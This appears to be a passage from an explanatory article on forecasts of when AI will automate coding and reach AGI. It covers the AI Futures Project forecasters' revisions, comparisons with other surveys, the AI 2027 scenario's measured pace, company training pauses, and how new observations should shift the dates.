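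In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland said their dates were slightly earlier than in April. Their update introduced a simple method that extrapolates coding uplift minus 1, which is the productivity engineers gain from AI. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 in August, an uplift of 20 when an AC arrives, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. With these inputs, uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an AC arrives in May 2028. Replacing the uplift of 20 with the full model's 32 makes the date about four months later.

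The full model combined this method with two others, one based on time horizons and one on the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the methods aren't independent. The same people chose the inputs, including the uncertain levels of revenue and task length that would correspond to an AC, and all three methods use the same projections of compute and research staff. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their views. Lifland had seen the simple method's results before he set his own inputs for uplift.

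The two lead forecasters still disagree by about two years. AI Futures Project attributes this partly to their settings for the model, but guesses that the biggest difference outside the model is intuition. Kokotajlo feels that coding agents are progressing towards an AC in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels that progress is slower. A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that more evidence had not brought them closer, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The November 2026 update covers AI research as a whole and doesn't continue this series.

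### Forecasts of broader milestones

Most other published forecasts are about AGI, which requires more than coding. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the July 2026 estimates were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

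AI Futures Project's closest equivalent is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to the reader who asked about the two forecasters' disagreement, Kokotajlo's median in August for this was less than two and a half years away, which means by early 2029. Lifland's median was January 2035 at the start of 2026, and in April he moved it about a year and a half earlier. Metaculus's forecast is therefore between theirs, while the institute's panel expects AGI well over a decade later than either forecaster.

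Some of that gap may come from the wording. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which AI Futures Project cites, found a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. The descriptions are similar but the medians are 69 years apart, so many of the respondents probably hadn't thought the question through. Someone can also forecast a later AGI date without forecasting a later AC, because they may expect software engineering to be automated long before law or medicine.

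Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (September 2026) describes a paper by more than 20 researchers with a forecast closer to coding. Some of the paper's tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. If METR's trend continues at its recent pace, the 80% time horizon reaches one work-month at about the same time, in April 2028. But a work-month on METR's tasks is easier than a month of real research, so the paper's date requires either faster progress or a smaller gap in difficulty between METR's tasks and real research.

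### Why the dates moved later and then earlier

The *AI 2027* forecasters have a longer record of forecasts for AGI than for coding, and AI Futures Project has published it with reasons for many of the changes. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, to the end of 2029 by August and to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November.

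Most of these revisions came from rethinking the method. Kokotajlo first revised his forecast after Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. Lifland revised his in July, after corrections to his model and METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced developers down, and again in November, in response to early results from the new AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo also cited slightly slower progress than he had expected.

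In April 2026 the forecasters revised their estimates, mainly because of new evidence. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Their reasons were new measurements of three models and METR's switch to a new set of tasks, on which the trend was faster. They also noticed how quickly people were adopting coding agents such as Claude Code, whose revenue had reached an annual rate of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

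Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an AC would need from three work-years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. In a simple calculation that starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 27 minutes, reaching three work-years takes 13.7 doublings, or 75 months at the old doubling time and 55 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one work-year cuts the 55 months to 48. About three quarters of the total reduction therefore comes from the faster trend and a quarter from the lower requirement. In the full model the total change was smaller, about a year and a half, because its doubling times shrink and its inputs also change.

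FutureSearch's forecaster revised his date on a different basis. He moved from 2032 to 2031 after listing similarities between real events and the scenario, such as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the company's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public. The 2032 date was FutureSearch's unadjusted figure, not the adjusted 2033. Mythos's skill at finding security flaws is evidence about what AI can do, but the political events are much weaker evidence about when AI will be able to take over a company's coding.

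These changes are small compared with earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by November 2020. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 by January 2024, partly because he had underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

Forecasters can check a detailed scenario's early predictions to estimate whether the rest will happen early or late. AI Futures Project graded one scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that time horizons were slightly ahead of schedule and AI's help with research was behind. It put the overall pace in April 2026 at roughly 65% of the scenario's.

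By August the estimate was 70–90%, depending on which measures AI Futures Project included and how it averaged them. Part of the increase may come from changes in method, because the group had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and compute. The least accurate prediction was for a survey measure of public attention to AI. A commenter pointed out that public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves, and one of the forecasters agreed that perhaps they should have left the measure out. Doing so would have raised the measured pace.

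The August review also compared events with the story. The part about early 2026, "Coding Automation", was close to what happened, but the part about mid-2026 apparently was not. In that part, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects and gives them priority for compute.

The forecasters convert the pace into a date by dividing the scenario's remaining time by the pace. They count 21 months from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to an AC at the start of 2027. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the same progress takes 28 months, until August 2027. At 60%, it takes 35 months, until March 2028.

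This calculation is probably too optimistic, because it applies one average pace to the whole scenario. The later part of the scenario is fast because AI is already speeding up research a lot, and this speedup is where reality is furthest behind. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026, while METR's estimates for January 2026 imply between about 1.03 and 1.27 times. If the shortfall persists, the real pace will fall further behind as the scenario accelerates. Part of the shortfall was there from the start, though, because of the lowered estimate for early 2025.

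### When companies slow down on purpose

Until August 2026, AI Futures Project had not made clear whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen without a deliberate slowdown. Its supplementary notes implied that it allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had assumed none. That month it decided that all its dates would assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. The dates it forecast in December 2025 and April 2026, shown in the table, may therefore rest on mixed assumptions.

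Companies soon broke the new condition, at least for short periods. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold during that time. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September until it had more safeguards. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

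A forecast that assumes full speed isn't wrong if the milestone comes late because companies paused. To forecast what will actually happen, one has to add the chance of a slowdown. Take Halstead's 60% chance of an AC by January 2030. If there is a 25% chance of a long slowdown, and it would cut the probability to 20%, the overall probability is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

and the median moves to January 2030.

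The pauses of 2026 were probably too short to have much direct effect. If the leading company stops all its research for a month, it loses a month, but it loses far less if it only stops its staff from using its best models. The central estimate for late 2026 is that AI makes overall progress about 1.35 times as fast, so a month without any AI help would set the company back about eight days. Any company can reach the milestone first, so if the leader pauses for six months and a rival two months behind carries on, the first AC arrives at most about two months late.

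Shelving a release doesn't directly delay an AC, because companies count the milestone internally, but it does hide progress from outsiders. Public models may stop improving while internal ones keep getting better, and a forecaster who mistakes this for slower progress will give too late a date. Lifland and Jurkovic's estimate that companies are 1.2 months ahead of their public models could be far too low for a company that holds back its best model.

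The pauses matter more as evidence that companies will stop when their systems alarm them, and that governments might make them stop. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to a report by the think tank IFP. AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for pacing American developers in August, less than two weeks before it adopted the full-speed condition.

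Such a slowdown is most likely in scenarios where AI improves fastest, because alarming abilities and incidents would come sooner. Allowing for slowdowns should therefore lower the chance of an AC in 2027 or 2028 more than it lowers the chance of one by 2040.

### Which observations should change the date

Only surprising news should change a forecast. When a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra had affected the August update, one of the forecasters said it had not, because the forecasting model already includes a more powerful system every few months. Redwood Research also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Someone who shares that expectation should barely change their forecast if it comes true, but should move to a later date if AI falls far short.

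How much a result should change a forecast also depends on why the forecaster expected a particular date. Epoch AI notes that people can have long timelines because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability. High scores should change the first group's minds much more than the second's.

The next table gives the effect of some possible surprises. The calculations use the constant growth rates from earlier and leave out feedback from AI research.

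| Observation | Change in the date |
|---|---|
| The best model's time horizon is twice as long as expected | 4 months earlier |
| The horizon doubles every 5 months instead of 4 | 6 months later if an SC needs 1.5 work-months, 13 if it needs ten work-years |
| Coding uplift turns out to be 1.5 instead of 2 | 5 months later |
| The extra productivity from AI doubles every 3.5 months instead of 5 | 6 months earlier |
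| The leading company's revenue grows 4x a year instead of 6x | 4 to 5 months later for each tenfold increase still needed |
| All leading companies stop research for six months | 6 months later |

These changes apply to a forecaster who trusts the measurement completely and uses only that method. A forecaster who gives coding uplift half the weight should move the date about half as much when an uplift estimate changes. The measured time horizon of one model can easily be off by a factor of two, so a single surprising result should move the date by only part of the four months.

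Kokotajlo would most like a good study of coding uplift every six months. The best current evidence on its growth is a pair of Anthropic staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, these figures mean that the extra productivity doubled every two months. But the first survey covered 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second was about Mythos, which was above the company's usual trend. Correcting for Mythos gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. With his other inputs unchanged, a doubling time of 3.5 months would move the forecast for an AC from May 2028 to November 2027.

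In December 2025 he also said that he would treat AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence for an earlier date, and revenue doubling or less as evidence for a later one. He thought at the time that benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow within a year or two, so he would also move his forecast earlier if they continued at the same pace.

The median can move later as time passes, even if nothing surprising happens. Lifland's December 2025 forecast gave a 10% chance of an AC by mid-2027. If that date passes without one and he learns nothing else, his new median is the date by which he had previously given a 55% chance of an AC. A smooth curve through his published figures puts that date in late 2033 or early 2034, more than a year after his previous median. AI Futures Project expects new data to reduce its uncertainty on average, but says that uncertainty could grow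 if an AC looks further off, because the remaining probability would then spread over more years.
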